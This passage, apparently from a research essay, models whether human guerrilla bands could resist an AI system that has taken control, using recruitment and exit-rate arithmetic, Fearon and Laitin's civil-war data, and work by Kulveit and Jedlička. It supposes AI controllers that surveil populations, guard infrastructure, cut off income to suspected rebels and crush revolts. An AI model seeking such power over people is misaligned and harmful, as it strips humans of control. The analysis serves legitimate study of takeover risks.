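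The formula for the size of an armed band, N = r/q, shows how the two explanations combine. Suppose poverty triples recruitment, r, from 400 to 1,200 people a year. If the exit rate, q, stays at 0.2, meaning a fifth of the fighters leave each year, the band grows from 2,000 to 6,000. If surveillance raises the exit rate to 2, the average fighter lasts six months and the band settles at 600. At an exit rate of 6, the average fighter lasts two months and the band settles at 200. With 1,200 recruits a year, the band falls below 500, the bottom of Fearon and Laitin's range, once the average fighter lasts less than five months.

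| Recruits a year (r) | Exit rate (q) | Average time in the band | Size of the band (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.2 | 5 years | 2,000 |
| 1,200 | 0.2 | 5 years | 6,000 |
| 1,200 | 2 | 6 months | 600 |
| 1,200 | 6 | 2 months | 200 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how Jedlička's argument about revolt could be right even if AI could predict and shut down unrest, as Kulveit and colleagues claim. The argument mainly concerns r, and the claim mainly concerns q. If both are correct, people would rebel often and fail quickly. In all three examples with 1,200 recruits a year, the band also loses 1,200 people a year once its size settles, so as many people could die in a small rebellion as in a large one.

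The example may overstate recruitment, because few people would join a band whose members last two months. A controller could also give people something to lose. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people lose most of their influence but live comfortably on redistributed income. If the controller cut off that income for anyone it suspected of rebellion, even people without jobs would risk their livelihood by joining. Mass unemployment would therefore not necessarily make recruitment easier.

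### Even, patchy or divided control

If an AI controller could find and reach people in the hills as easily as in a city, Fearon and Laitin's argument implies that guerrilla bands would rarely last long enough to start a war. Small secret groups might still carry out bombings, as the IRA did, but an AI controller might close its borders to them and reject legal limits on what it could do to them.

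A controller might instead guard data centres, power stations, mines and ports and neglect everywhere else, because it gained nothing from governing poor villages. Suppose that 80 percent of the 1,200 yearly recruits live in guarded areas, where the exit rate is 6, and 20 percent live in neglected areas, where it is 0.4. The guarded areas would then support 160 fighters and the neglected areas 600, for a total of 760, compared with 200 if the exit rate were 6 everywhere. If all the recruits could move to the neglected areas, the total would be 3,000.

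The weak-state account fits this kind of patchy control best, since many governments had similar control after decolonisation. But people in the neglected areas might survive mainly because the controller ignored them. If neither side attacked the other, there would be no insurgency. If these people attacked the guarded sites, they would be fighting where the controller was strongest, and they might give it a reason to extend its reach. Their survival would therefore be poor evidence that humans could take the infrastructure back.

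Control might also be divided among several AI systems, or between AI systems and countries still run by humans. Jedlička thinks AI will spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their institutions differ, and he doubts forecasts of a uniform, worldwide loss of human power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, lists a wide range of possible outcomes once someone builds AGI, including a takeover by misaligned AI, competitors soon catching up, and existing governments coping.

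Division would give insurgents borders to cross and possible sponsors. In RAND's data, insurgents with a state sponsor won far more often than those whose sponsor had withdrawn. The literature on lasting dictatorships also treats outside powers as important. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts extremely long rule provided the regime is protected from outside threats, and *Stable totalitarianism* lists external forces, internal resistance and changes in values among the things that brought down past totalitarian regimes.

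But rivalry might not favour humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to push governments to hand more of their defence and administration to AI, so a human-run state that tried to resist an AI-run neighbour might lose control of its own systems. An AI system could arm human groups against its rivals, as governments often arm foreign rebels, but a victory would then mostly benefit the sponsor. Rival systems could also agree not to arm humans at all. Caplan's argument that coexistence weakens dictatorships may not apply to AI systems, since it relies on future leaders becoming demoralised when they see how people live abroad.

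### Would AI control be weak at first?

New states are especially prone to civil war in their first two years, so we might expect AI systems to be vulnerable soon after they take control. This would be most plausible if they took over suddenly, because human armies would still have their weapons, and the AI systems might have few robots and know little about remote districts. The Soviet government similarly lacked local knowledge in western Ukraine in 1944, although it had overwhelming force.

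New states were weak partly because the imperial troops had left, but the gradual takeover that Kulveit and colleagues describe would involve no such withdrawal. By the time people realised they had lost control, AI systems might have been keeping the records and running the police for years. The period of weakness would have come earlier, while humans still held most of the important posts and could change course through ordinary politics. Jedlička also thinks the worst conflict might come before AI is very powerful. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect such AI.

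Even if there were a weak period, an insurgency might not benefit from it for long. Suppose that 1,200 people join each year and that the exit rate is 0.2 while the controller is weak. A band would grow from nothing to about 200 members after two months and almost 2,000 after two years. If the controller then raised the exit rate to 6, a band of 2,000 would shrink to about 290 in six months. An early start would therefore have a lasting effect only if it stopped the controller from extending its reach, and we can't tell from the estimate for new states how often rebels manage that.

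A controller that was growing stronger would also have trouble making peace. Fearon argues that rebels refuse a settlement when they expect the government to recover and break its promises. People would have even more reason to distrust an AI system that was quickly gaining power, particularly if no court or foreign government could hold it to an agreement. Both sides might then fight even though a settlement would be better for both.

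### Why the data on human states give no probability

Fearon and Laitin's model cannot reliably estimate the risk of an insurgency against an AI controller far richer than any country in its data. The model assumes that every additional $1,000 per head reduces the odds of war by the same percentage, which may be a reasonable approximation for those countries but not for such a controller. If the controller's resources came to $95,050 per head, ten times the income at the ninetieth percentile, the model would give an otherwise median country an implausible yearly risk of about one in seven quadrillion.

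A more basic problem is that the income coefficient summarises how human states worked between 1945 and 1999. It combines the effects of richer citizens and stronger governments. If AI control separated a population's income from its ruler's strength, the coefficient would no longer have a clear meaning. More data of the same kind would not help, because every government in the sample worked through people.

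The definition of civil war is another problem. Fearon and Laitin count a conflict only if at least 100 people die on each side. An AI controller that fought entirely with machines might have no deaths on its side, so a rebellion against it could last for years, destroy thousands of robots and kill many people without counting as a civil war. A model that predicts civil wars under this definition therefore cannot give the probability of such a rebellion.

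Finally, Fearon and Laitin could estimate yearly risks because they had thousands of country-years, and a country that didn't fit the pattern made little difference to the average. If one AI system controlled the whole world, there would be only one case, with no others to average out its peculiarities. Its behaviour might depend on details of its design or goals that have no equivalent among human governments.
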